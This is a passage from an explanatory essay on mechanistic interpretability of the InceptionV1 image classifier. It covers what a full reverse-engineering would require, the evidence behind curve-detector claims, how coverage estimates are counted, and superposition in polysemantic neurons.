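# Can circuit analysis nearly explain a small vision model?

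## What would count as a near-complete explanation of an image classifier?

Circuit analysis is a method for studying trained neural networks. Researchers try to find out what a network's internal units respond to, and how the weights between those units (numbers that set the strength of each connection) turn one layer of responses into the next. Much of this work concerns image classifiers, programs that take a photograph and return a label such as "Siberian husky". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them over a million or so labelled photographs until the program's labels are mostly right. The people who trained a classifier can therefore measure its accuracy precisely without knowing how it tells a husky from an Eskimo dog. Circuit analysts hope to work out the classifier's method from its weights, and the most ambitious want to do this for a whole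 network.

### From pixels to a label

A convolutional network receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). It processes these numbers with filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three wide and three high. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight over it, and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter and repeats this until it has covered the image.

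Take a strip of a greyscale image, dark on the left and bright on the right, and a filter for vertical edges:

```
strip                filter
2  2  8  8  8        -1  0  1
2  2  8  8  8        -1  0  1
2  2  8  8  8        -1  0  1
```

At the leftmost position, each row gives (−1 × 2) + (0 × 2) + (1 × 8) = 6, so the three rows together give 18. One step to the right, the filter covers a 2 and two 8s in each row, and the sum is again 18. After one more step, it lies wholly on the bright side, where the −1 and the 1 cancel, and the sum is 0. The network then adds the filter's bias, a constant. If the bias is −5, the three results become 13, 13 and −5. Finally, the network applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The results, 13, 13 and 0, are the filter's activations, and they mark where the edge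 is. On a strip with its bright half on the left, all three activations would be zero. This filter detects only edges that run from dark to bright, so detecting edges that run from bright to dark requires a second filter with the signs reversed.

A real layer applies dozens or hundreds of filters, and each produces a map of activations. The first layer's filters take the image's red, green and blue channels as input, and the second layer's filters take the first layer's maps. The second layer can therefore combine edges at neighbouring positions into a corner or a curve, and later layers can combine curves into circles. Between some layers the network shrinks the maps by pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small window. At the end it averages each map to one number, and a last layer of weights turns those numbers into a score for every class. Softmax converts the scores to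 probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results over all classes.

Stanford's course notes, *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe the whole network as a single function from raw pixels to class scores. Anyone with the weights could in principle calculate those scores with pencil and paper, but the arithmetic alone would not explain why these particular numbers produce the right label.

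### InceptionV1 and the terms of the trade

Circuit analysts have studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, more than any other network. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet contest and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). The contest supplied about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights. Most of them are in "Inception modules", where 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters work in parallel on the same input, with narrow 1×1 layers before the larger filters to save computation. A single copy of the network, given one crop of each image, leaves the correct label out of its top five guesses on 10.07% of the validation images. The network was small for its accuracy. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of deep learning, reports 7 million parameters (weights and biases) for InceptionV1, compared with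 60 million for AlexNet, which won the contest in 2012, and 138 million for VGG-19.

In this literature, a *neuron* is one filter together with its map. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 filters, and each yields 112 × 112 = 12,544 activations on a single photograph. Circuit analysts count these as 64 neurons rather than about 800,000 because each filter applies the same weights everywhere. By that count, the network has about 10,000 neurons. One neuron can still have many weights. For example, a 3×3 filter that takes 64 maps as input has 576.

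The word *feature* is looser. In *Zoom In*, the essay that introduced the circuits programme, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define it as a scalar function of the input, a number that varies with some property of the image. They claim that the features of a trained network correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a direction across many neurons may track one property more cleanly than any single neuron does. Gorton (2024) revisited the early layers of InceptionV1 to extract such directions with a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder. A *circuit* is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In one circuit from *Zoom In*, wheel and window features feed a car detector.

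The standard way to test what a unit does is *ablation*, which means replacing its activation with zero, an average or its value on another image, and seeing what the network can no longer do well. Chris Olah reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (slides from a 2020 talk) that when his team at OpenAI removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. But ablation can overstate a unit's importance. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, remarks in *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP* (2021) that zeroing a neuron might hurt a network far more than retraining it from scratch without that neuron would. Some of the damage may occur because the later layers have adapted to a signal that is suddenly missing.

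### Explaining the label and explaining the weights

Someone who asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "husky" may be satisfied with an explanation of its behaviour, such as that the label depended on the face and ears and would have changed if they had been hidden. Olah and colleagues note that most interpretability research seeks simple explanations of this kind for the whole network. Circuit analysis instead tries to explain why the weights between neurons are positive in some places and negative in others, and so what the network would compute on any image.

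An explanation can predict a classifier's labels on ordinary photographs and still be wrong about how it computes them. Olah's slides include the example of a neuron that fires on photographs of dogs' heads. It might detect heads, snouts over a large area, or a fur texture that occurs only on heads. These three hypotheses predict nearly the same activations and labels on ordinary photographs, but their predictions differ on unusual pictures, and they require different weights.

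Claims about weights are also easy to refute, because a researcher who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when someone edits its weights. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a statement about a dozen neurons is much narrower than a statement about what the model does. They suppose that enough small statements would add up to the large one, but in 2020 this was only a hope. A complete explanation of one network would test it.

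### Olah's challenge and his three definitions

In the same 2020 talk, Olah challenged the field to fully understand just one neural network, writing that no human being understood any non-trivial one. InceptionV1 seemed to him the obvious target because of the work already done on it. The task, which he called "not at all easy", was to understand all the neurons correctly and then the weights between them. The neurons come first because a weight of 0.8 between two unidentified neurons is meaningless, much like a line of code with every variable name missing. Only the first layer avoids this problem, since its inputs are plain colours.

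Olah thought a single success would be very valuable, even if it took immense effort, because it would show that a network can be fully explained, which many researchers doubted. Some held that seemingly meaningful neurons were artefacts, or that networks relied mainly on textures and patterns imperceptible to people. Fully explaining one network would resolve those doubts for at least that case. Olah gives a sense of the effort involved in a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, where he guesses that any interesting real network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel would be for someone who knew nothing about it.

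The slides left open how to formalise "fully understand". Olah supplied an answer the next year in *Interpretability*, his section of a call for proposals on AI alignment research from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It offers three ways to make "fully reverse engineer" precise.

**A theory of every neuron.** The first definition requires saying what every neuron (or every feature, if one works with directions) does, then proving it layer by layer from the pixels up, as in a proof by induction. Each step takes the theories of the previous layer's neurons as given and shows that the weights combine the features they describe into the feature claimed for the next neuron. For example, if we accept that one neuron detects curves and another detects straight lines, we must show that the weights of a supposed circle detector combine these features to detect circles. Olah sees this approach as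 useful for safety work because the same procedure could verify some claims about what a model will not do.

Even one such theory requires a lot of evidence. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) separates several claims implied by "this neuron detects curves". Curves themselves, rather than something correlated with them, must cause the neuron to fire. It must respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and it must have no meaningful second function. The analogy with mathematical induction is also imperfect, because the steps of an induction are exact and can be chained without accumulating error, while theories of neurons are approximate. In a crude model, the theory of each layer holds on 99% of images, failures in different layers are independent, and one failure spoils the result. Over 22 layers, the whole chain then holds on about 80% of images. At 95% per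 layer, it holds on about 32%. Real errors may cancel or shrink as they pass through the network, but researchers would have to show that they do.

**A theory of every parameter.** Under the second definition, a near-complete explanation accounts for every weight. Olah's example is the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector in the next layer, which must be positive only at the bottom of the filter because cars have wheels at the bottom. He would also like the theory to predict weights that nobody has looked at yet, or what happens when someone changes the weights. He concedes that the effects of such changes are often hard to predict, even for people who fully understand that part of the network.

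How much detail about individual weights must a near-complete explanation include? Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) say in *Visualizing Weights* that they generally look at the largest weights, because each neuron also has a long tail of small ones that is impractical to inspect. They do not know how much that tail matters. A neuron's function also does not determine the size of its weights. If the bias and all incoming weights of a neuron inside one of InceptionV1's modules are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved, the network computes exactly what it did before, because ReLU(2z) = 2 × ReLU(z). A theory that accounted for the actual values of the weights would therefore have to include the history of training.

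Under the third definition, an explanation is near-complete if someone who understands the theory can write weights by hand that reproduce the network, without consulting the original. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls being able to do this "a very high standard for understanding systems". His group has tried it on InceptionV1's curve detectors. The ban on consulting the original prevents copying, which requires no understanding. Christiano thinks the ban is sensible at first but a handicap in the long run, when researchers would learn most by comparing the two versions and tracing each difference. He would also accept a replacement with a different architecture, as long as it is an efficient function of the earlier neurons and swapping it in doesn't degrade performance.

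Olah judged that his colleagues had roughly met all three definitions for the curve circuits. Work on other circuits could meet some definitions without meeting all three. A project that identified every neuron and confirmed each from its large weights, but left the small weights unexplained, would roughly meet the first definition and fail the second. It could also fail the third, because recognising that a neuron detects dogs' heads is easier than saying how strongly it should fire for a head half hidden behind a fence.

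Voss and colleagues found that in networks that average their feature maps at the end, the weights of the last few layers form horizontal bands. A theory of training that predicted the bands would explain a pattern in thousands of parameters without identifying what any neuron detects. A hand-written network might also match the original's accuracy by a different method, especially under Christiano's looser rules. Its author would then have understood the task better than they understood the original network.

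Olah called the goal aspirational and was open to different ways of reaching it. A network designed to be interpretable would qualify if it performed as well as an ordinary one and was as easy to train. He also warned that fully explaining one modern network would still leave the field far from a general method for networks of any size. That seems right. Success with InceptionV1 would refute the claim that such networks are unintelligible in principle, but it would not settle how much work it would take to explain a much larger one.

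### Nearly, by what measure?

Nobody has claimed a full explanation of InceptionV1, and whether a partial one is "nearly complete" depends on what is counted. Neurons are the easiest unit to count, but the network's parameters are not spread evenly over them. In Szegedy and colleagues' table of layers, the last two modules and the final layer hold about half of the parameters. Explaining everything before them would cover about 68% of the output channels of the layers and modules, but only 49% of the parameters.

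The network's parts also rank differently when measured by their effect on accuracy. The curve circuits contain about 50,000 parameters, less than 1% of the network, but in the experiment that Christiano discusses, zeroing the curve neurons lowers accuracy by 3.3%. A small part can therefore affect accuracy more than its size suggests, and presumably many larger parts affect it less than their size suggests.

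Two networks can be equally accurate without computing the same thing. InceptionV1 gets about 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images wrong. A substitute with the same error rate could get a different 5,000 wrong, and the two would then disagree on about 10,000 images, a fifth of the set. An explanation of this network, rather than of image classification in general, therefore has to reproduce its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

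Another measure is the share of images on which the explanation predicts the network's output. This average can hide complete failures on some classes. With 50,000 images split evenly among 1,000 classes, an explanation that works on 99% of images could fail on every image in ten classes. A similar problem arises with a single neuron. The curve detector that Cammarata and colleagues examined most closely is active in only 11% of cases, and mostly weakly. Strong firing reliably indicates a curve but is very rare. When activation levels are weighted by their contribution to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves make up 55%. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible, since many of the pictures labelled as something else turned out to contain faint curves. A sceptic could instead take the 55% as a sign that "curve detector"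 describes little more than half of what the neuron does.

Olah wrote in 2021 that about 30% of InceptionV1, measured by neuron count, had been reverse engineered. That figure doesn't measure how much of the network's accuracy those neurons would preserve on their own.

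## How are features and circuits read from a trained network, and how much has been covered?

Olah's figure of 30% depends on how much evidence an analyst requires before counting a neuron as understood. His team at OpenAI illustrated its standard with a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, the last of the five layers of early vision. The ten appear to detect curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. They are a useful test case because curves fall between edges, which almost everyone agrees networks detect, and ears or faces, whose supposed detectors many researchers suspected of responding to something else.

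Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and recommend using the same seven to test any other neuron. Several come from neuroscience, where experimenters have long shown pictures to animals and recorded which cells fire.

### Seven tests on one family of neurons

*Feature visualization* generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. A program starts from random noise, calculates which change to each pixel would raise the neuron's activation, shifts all the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats this many times. For the curve detectors, the result is always a picture of a curve, even when the researchers reward the program for producing varied pictures. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation, so the method separates correlation from causation, as Olah points out in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside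 neural networks*. For example, many of the photographs that most excite neuron 379 of mixed3b show clocks, but its optimised picture shows a curve with contrasting colours on its two sides and some faint lines at right angles to it. If the neuron detected clocks, the picture would presumably contain hands or numerals. The picture shows only what excites the neuron most, so a second stimulus with a weaker effect would not appear in it. Some researchers also doubt that such artificial images reveal much about how a network handles photographs.

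Dataset examples fill part of that gap. Analysts run the ImageNet photographs through the network and sort them by how strongly the neuron fires. For the curve detectors, the photographs with the highest activations reliably contain curves at the expected orientation, and those with moderate activations contain flatter or tilted ones. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, and his groups fell into different activation ranges. This test can expose a second stimulus that matters in practice if it is common enough to appear in the sample. It cannot show which part of a photograph made the neuron fire, so this evidence alone would not resolve the problem with the clocks.

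Synthetic images let researchers vary one property at a time. The team used a program to draw curves with different orientations, radii, colours and backgrounds. Olah and colleagues report that the detectors fire only near the expected orientation, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. Some simple drawings push the activation 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness make little difference, which rules out the possibility that the detectors respond to a colour or texture that merely tends to accompany curves. However, barely visible changes in orientation or radius can shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the description "fires for curves at this angle" is right on average but badly wrong for some curves that look almost the same. Researchers also can't draw every possible shape. The team tested sharp corners as a likely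 alternative to curves, but could have missed alternatives that nobody thought to test.

The researchers test all ten curve detectors at once by gradually rotating photographs that excite one of them. That detector stops firing as the one for the next orientation starts. Together, the ten cover all orientations except for some gaps, where other neurons in the layer respond to double curves. Ten neurons with unrelated functions would be very unlikely to behave like this. The test could still miss a second stimulus that all ten respond to, because that stimulus might rotate along with the curves.

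The other three tests use the weights. If a neuron detects curves, its incoming weights should combine the features detected by the previous layer in a way that detects curves. The weights of these neurons do this, with simpler curve detectors and line detectors, suitably arranged, as the main inputs. The same weights apply to every possible image, so this check doesn't depend on which images researchers chose to test. Olah and colleagues see no sign in the weights that anything else makes the neurons fire, but they add that many of the smaller weights have no known role. Small weights can matter together, since a hundred weights of 0.02 can add up to as much as one weight of 2.

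Analysts also follow the outgoing weights of the curve detectors. The neurons that take input from these detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and their weights combine the curves as one would expect for those shapes. This is good evidence that the response to curves affects later layers and is not just a by-product. It is weaker evidence that the detectors have no second function, because that function might lie in connections that nobody has managed to interpret.

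The last test is to write the weights by hand, which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did in *Curve Circuits*. Their artificial neurons approximate the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations.

Olah and colleagues concede that even together, the tests do not exclude a rare second stimulus. They show that curves make these neurons fire and that anything else that does so is either uncommon or weak in its effect. An uncommon pattern can still appear in many photographs. A mixed3b neuron has 28 × 28 = 784 activations per photograph, so a pattern that occurs at one position in a thousand, scattered at random, would appear in slightly more than half of all photographs. A random sample of 800 positions would still miss it completely 45% of the time. Cammarata sampled equally from each band of activation, so he was more likely to catch anything that makes the neuron fire strongly.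 The tests are more likely to have missed weak second causes, which would matter most to someone trying to extend exact claims about neurons up through 22 layers.

The tests also work on features that nobody expected. High-low frequency detectors fire when one side of their receptive field contains a fine-grained pattern and the other a smooth one, as often happens where a sharp object meets a blurred background. These detectors confused the researchers at first, which is some evidence against the charge that analysts find only what they set out to find. Testing higher-level neurons with images is more laborious. Testing a dog-head detector with synthetic images, for example, requires rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from many angles. Olah and colleagues find that the weight-based arguments stay easy to apply in later layers, but that can hold only where analysts already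 understand the neurons that supply the inputs.

### How to read a grid of weights

The weights between two layers form an array with four indices: the input neuron, the output neuron, and a horizontal and a vertical offset. Fixing the two neurons leaves a small grid. Between a simpler curve detector in mixed3a and a full curve detector in mixed3b, the grid is 5×5. Each number in it gives the effect on the later neuron when the earlier one fires at that offset. Here are two such grids for a later neuron that detects arches. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Olah and colleagues describe:

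```
from early arch detector     from early bowl detector
 0   1   3   1   0            0   0  -2   0   0
 1   3   0   3   1            0  -2   0  -2   0
 3   0  -1   0   3           -2   0   0   0  -2
 0  -1  -1  -1   0            0   0   0   0   0
 0   0  -1   0   0            0   0   0   0   0
```

Suppose the image contains an arch and the early arch detector has an activation of 1 at the five positions where the weight is 3. The later neuron receives 5 × 3 = 15. A fragment that excites the early detector at only one of those positions contributes 3. If the whole arch sits one row lower, all five activations are multiplied by weights of zero and contribute nothing. If the early bowl detector (a bowl is an upside-down arch) fires at the original five positions, it contributes −10. The later neuron thus detects a large curve by combining small pieces of similar orientation that lie along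 it, while pieces that bend the opposite way suppress the neuron. When the two detectors differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve where they align better.

A curve detector in mixed3b has 256 grids of weights, one for each output neuron in mixed3a, for a total of 6,400 numbers. For each neuron in early vision, Olah's team published the weights to the 50 neurons in the previous layer most strongly connected to it, so that readers could check for cherry-picking. For a curve detector, this leaves out about four fifths of the grids.

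Another way to cope with the number of grids is to look for recurring combinations of inputs. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues apply non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights using a few weighted groups of input neurons. Two groups account for much of the input to six high-low frequency detectors. Neurons in one group respond to fine patterns and those in the other to smooth patterns, and each detector arranges the two groups at a different angle. This summary is easier to follow than hundreds of grids, but a group may combine inputs that have little in common. The ReLU also acts on individual neurons rather than groups, which makes it harder to work out when a neuron will fire.

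The network doesn't actually store the 5×5 grids in this form. The 5×5 filters read only the output of the narrow 1×1 layer in front of them, called a bottleneck. Write x for the input activations, b for the bottleneck and y for the output, with p for a position and d for an offset:

```
bottleneck:       b_k(p) = ReLU( Σ_i U_ki · x_i(p) + c_k )
output:           y_j(p) = ReLU( Σ_k Σ_d V_jk(d) · b_k(p+d) + e_j )
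multiplied out:   W_ji(d) = Σ_k V_jk(d) · U_ki
```

The last line gives the grid from input neuron i to output neuron j. It multiplies the weight into each bottleneck neuron by the weight out of it, then adds the products. Voss and colleagues call the results expanded weights. They prefer to skip over the bottleneck because its few neurons hold so much information that they are often polysemantic.

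According to Szegedy and colleagues' layer table, the 5×5 branch of mixed3b reduces 256 input channels to 32 and then produces 96 output channels. The network stores 256 × 32 + 25 × 32 × 96 = 84,992 weights for this branch, and multiplying them out gives 25 × 256 × 96 = 614,400 expanded weights. Most of the expanded weights therefore cannot vary independently, and a researcher who counts "explained weights" has to specify whether they are stored or expanded weights.

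As Olah and colleagues note, the multiplication also ignores the ReLU inside the bottleneck. This is harmless where the bottleneck neurons are active, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, but the shortcut can fail completely where they are inactive. Suppose one bottleneck neuron computes ReLU(A − B), another computes ReLU(B − A), and the output neuron adds the two. Multiplying the weights gives (A − B) + (B − A) = 0, so A and B seem to have no influence. The actual output is the size of the difference between them, which is 3 when A = 5 and B = 2.

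Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a boundary detector, neuron 345 of mixed3b. It takes input from high-low frequency detectors that face in opposite directions, since an object may be on the sharp or the blurred side of a boundary. A neuron for fine patterns two layers back excites the boundary detector in one situation and inhibits it in the other. Its influence is strong in both, but the expanded weights average the two effects to nearly nothing. Researchers can instead compute the gradient (the effect of a small change in the earlier neuron) on a particular image, or search for the largest gradient that any image can produce. Either method gives a more accurate account but replaces one grid with several cases.

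In some cases, multiplying the weights of successive layers reveals a pattern that is hard to see in one layer's weights. Neuron 208 of mixed3b takes its strongest inputs from five neurons that compare colour with its absence, and these are hard to interpret as a group. The expanded weights, which link the neuron to the layer before those inputs, show that it responds to a lack of colour in the centre of its receptive field.

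### Cars and dogs' heads

Some object detectors can be read the same way. The car detector that draws on wheels and windows is in mixed4c, several layers after the curve detectors. Its weights from window detectors are positive towards the top of the grid, and its weights from wheel detectors are positive lower down. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues check this arrangement without choosing input neurons beforehand. For each position in the grid, they generate the image that best fits the weights from all the input neurons taken together. The resulting mosaic has windows above and wheels below.

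This reading predicts that, in new images, a car on its roof should excite the neuron less than one on its wheels, and a row of wheels along the bottom should excite it somewhat even without a car. However, the reading uses only one image per position, so it cannot show when a position responds to two very different things. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature from this one neuron across several that mainly detect dogs.

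A circuit for dogs' heads runs over more layers. Olah and colleagues trace two mirrored pathways through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, so evidence for one direction counts against the other. The network then combines them in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. The positions of the weights fit this account. For instance, the neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side.

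The network could have used a cruder detector, such as a neuron that fires for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The circuit is therefore better evidence than the car example that the network builds objects from parts in the right places. But Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the later detectors also receive information about parts of the head by more direct routes, outside the two pathways. Their diagram explains how the network could recognise a head facing either direction, but not how much of the final activation comes through those pathways.

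### Rotated copies and the fifty-fold saving

Many neurons are near copies of others, so analysts don't have to study each one from scratch. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes families of neurons that detect the same thing at different orientations, sizes or colours. A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in some set, which means that transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output.

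For the curve detectors, x is a patch of an image, f(x) lists the ten activations, and g turns the patch by a tenth of a circle. If the activations are (9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), turning the patch by 36 degrees should move each activation one place along, to (1, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Convolutional networks have this property for sideways and vertical shifts by design, because they apply each filter at every position. InceptionV1 wasn't designed to have it for rotation, but training produced the rotated copies.

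The weights share the symmetry. If a rotation T takes neurons a and b to other members of their respective families, the grid of weights from T(a) to T(b) should match the grid from a to b, rotated by the same angle. Ten early and ten late curve detectors have 100 grids between them. If each grid depends only on the angle between the two detectors, apart from that rotation, ten grids determine the other 90.

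Olah has claimed that equivariance can simplify circuits in early vision by up to a factor of 50. Rotation alone gives a factor of ten in the example above, and families that vary in two ways could give more. Colour contrast detectors, for instance, vary in both orientation and the pair of colours they compare, so ten orientations and five colour pairs would make 50 copies. If the full factor applied to the curve circuits, their roughly 50,000 parameters would reduce to about 1,000 distinct numbers, few enough for a determined person to read in a long afternoon.

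There are several reasons to treat 50 as a ceiling. Someone has to find the families first, which Olah and colleagues say can take considerable work. Some families are missing copies. The copies are also approximate, so an analyst who studies one and assumes the rest match will miss any exceptions in their wiring. The published diagram of curve-to-curve weights uses four detectors that the researchers selected for their clean weights and even spacing, so it shows the symmetry at its best.

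The saving from equivariance also shrinks with depth. Rotated families are common in early vision, but mirror-image pairs become more typical in the middle layers, and a pair saves at most a factor of two. Variation in colour lasts until about the seventh or eighth layer. Most of the network's parameters lie beyond early vision, where equivariance helps least. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Christiano concludes from this that researchers should be content to understand smaller pieces, because they won't always have so much symmetry to exploit.

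Olah and colleagues also used equivariance to test whether their feature families were real. They trained a new network, roughly modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. If curves, object boundaries and parted fur were natural families, the network should learn detectors for them. It did, in the layer corresponding to mixed3b. The design forced the copies to exist, so only the choice of features is informative. The researchers did not try to tune the network and its accuracy was very poor, so the experiment does not show whether these families would be enough for a good classifier.

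### What the 30% counts

In his 2020 slides, Olah reported that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. He estimated the same overall proportion, 30%, in 2021. Early vision has 1,056 neurons, so 80% of them is about 845. The other 2,150 or so understood neurons must be among the roughly 8,900 in the later layers, so coverage there is only about 24%.

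The early-vision figure has a catalogue behind it. Olah set out to spend at least a little time on every neuron in the network, and his team sorted those of the first five layers into families:

| Layer | Neurons | Families that the team identified include |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges at particular angles; contrasts between colours |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges regardless of which side is dark; contrasts between colours; coarse patterns |
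| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer); textures; tiny curves and corners |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves; high-low frequency changes; absence of colour; small circles; triangles |
| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries; full curves; spirals; parted fur; eyes; crude heads |

Many of the unclassified neurons are in mixed3b. They can't be described simply in terms of lines and colours, and they aren't specific to any object. Some seem to be early steps towards detecting an animal's body part, but they also respond to many other things. Mixed3b holds 45% of the neurons in early vision, so these neurons could make up much of the unclassified fifth. The layer also feeds the rest of the network, so anyone analysing later layers starts with an incomplete account of their inputs.

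Listing a neuron in the catalogue requires much less evidence than passing the seven tests. The team wrote whole articles about some neurons but spent only a few minutes on many others. It regarded some families as probably real, and others as convenient groupings or low-confidence guesses. A plausible label can also be too broad. An automated method that matches neurons to labelled images associated neuron 372 of mixed3b with cats, but the team concluded that the neuron detects whiskers pointing left. Someone using the broader label would expect the neuron to fire for a cat seen from behind, even though its whiskers would be hidden.

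The total of 1,056 equals the number of output channels in the five layers, so it omits the bottleneck neurons inside mixed3a and mixed3b. Szegedy and colleagues' table lists 272 of those. Counting them all as unexplained would lower the coverage of early vision from 80% to about 64%. That may be too harsh, since the expanded weights describe what the bottlenecks do jointly, but those weights ignore the ReLU that makes the bottlenecks nonlinear.

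The share of neurons understood is an even poorer guide to the share of connections understood, because a weight's meaning depends on the neurons at both ends. If the understood neurons were spread at random within each part of the network, 80% coverage would mean that both ends were understood for 64% of connections. In the later layers, 24% coverage would mean about 6%. The real figure for the later layers is probably higher, because analysts tend to work outwards from neurons they already know, as they did with the dogs' heads. It would still be far below what "30% reverse engineered" suggests.

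Understanding the neurons at both ends of a weight is necessary but not sufficient to explain the weight. When Olah gave his 2021 interview, the largest circuits that researchers had carefully understood were the curve circuits, with about 50,000 parameters. Early vision, the best-explored part of the network, has about 650,000 parameters by Szegedy and colleagues' table, so the curve circuits make up roughly 8% of it. This comparison is loose because multiplying out the bottlenecks changes the number of weights, but a more careful count is very unlikely to raise the share to 80%. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues suspect that the long tail of small weights could also matter a good deal, because polysemantic neurons may depend on many small connections.

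The 30% of neurons covered also don't represent 30% of the work, because analysts began with neurons that have recognisable functions and lie close to the input. Christiano's comments suggest that curve detectors may be among the easiest circuits in the network, and that replacing even one randomly chosen neuron might be much harder. He saw very few examples of deep understanding outside low-level vision. A better way to measure progress would be to draw, say, 100 neurons at random from all layers and apply the seven tests to each. The share that passed would estimate coverage without favouring the neurons that are easiest to explain.

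Nobody seems to have published a newer count for the whole network. The team had expected some of its work to carry over to other networks because it also found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. Olah and colleagues called that evidence anecdotal. Five years later, Longon (2025) wrote in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* that findings on how InceptionV1 recognises objects despite changes in their appearance were still limited, and that other architectures were still largely unexplored. He studied ResNet18, which, unlike InceptionV1, has a residual stream that carries activations past some of the layers. Many channels in ResNet18's middle blocks respond to the same feature at different sizes.

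## Can neurons that respond to unrelated things be separated into clear features?

Neuron 55 of mixed4e, one of InceptionV1's later layers, responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues found no sign that these share some visual property that people overlook. Images optimised to excite the neuron contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each clearly recognisable. An analyst who called this polysemantic neuron a cat detector would misinterpret its response to the front of a car.

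Polysemantic neurons also make the weights hard to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, each weight between them is a single number that covers 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings, so it doesn't show which pairs matter. Olah imagines auditing a network for bias. If a "female" neuron excited a "nurse" neuron and inhibited a "doctor" neuron, the auditor would probably conclude that the network was biased. But it would be hard to conclude anything if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excited a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron. Olah asks whether researchers could "unfold" such a network into a larger one whose neurons have one meaning each.

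### Three features in two dimensions

Unfolding makes most sense if the mixing serves a purpose. Olah and colleagues think it does, because the network has a separate car detector in mixed4c and then spreads cars over the dog neurons of the next layer. They called this superposition and suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same spot in a photograph, so later layers can usually tell which one is present.

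Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reproduced the effect in networks small enough to analyse mathematically. Each network compresses a list of feature values into fewer numbers, then reconstructs the list using the same weights and a ReLU. For three equally important and equally rare features compressed into two numbers, the best arrangement is three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read out a feature, the network multiplies the two stored numbers by the two numbers of that feature's direction and adds the products. The same calculation on any two of the directions gives their overlap, −0.5. If every feature that is present has a value of 1, the results are:

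```
present        stored numbers    read-out             after ReLU
1              (1.0, 0.00)       (1.0, -0.5, -0.5)    (1.0, 0.0, 0.0)
1 and 2        (0.5, 0.87)       (0.5,  0.5, -1.0)    (0.5, 0.5, 0.0)
1, 2 and 3     (0.0, 0.00)       (0.0,  0.0,  0.0)    (0.0, 0.0, 0.0)
```

The network recovers a feature exactly when it occurs alone, because the overlaps with the other features are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. When two features occur together, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three occur, they cancel out, and the output is the same as for an empty image. This arrangement therefore works only if features are rare. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of non-empty images contain more than one feature, compared with 57% if each is present half the time.

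Packing in more features also makes weak features harder to recover. Five features in two dimensions form a pentagon, in which neighbouring directions overlap by +0.31. A ReLU alone doesn't remove positive overlaps, so the network also needs a negative bias, and longer directions to compensate for it. With directions of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a feature of strength 1 produces an output of roughly 1, and its neighbours' outputs are 0. But a feature of strength 0.5 produces an output of a little over a quarter, and one of strength 0.3 produces 0.

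Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why in the simplest case, two features in one dimension. Any linear read-out leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, while the share left unexplained by a ReLU read-out shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

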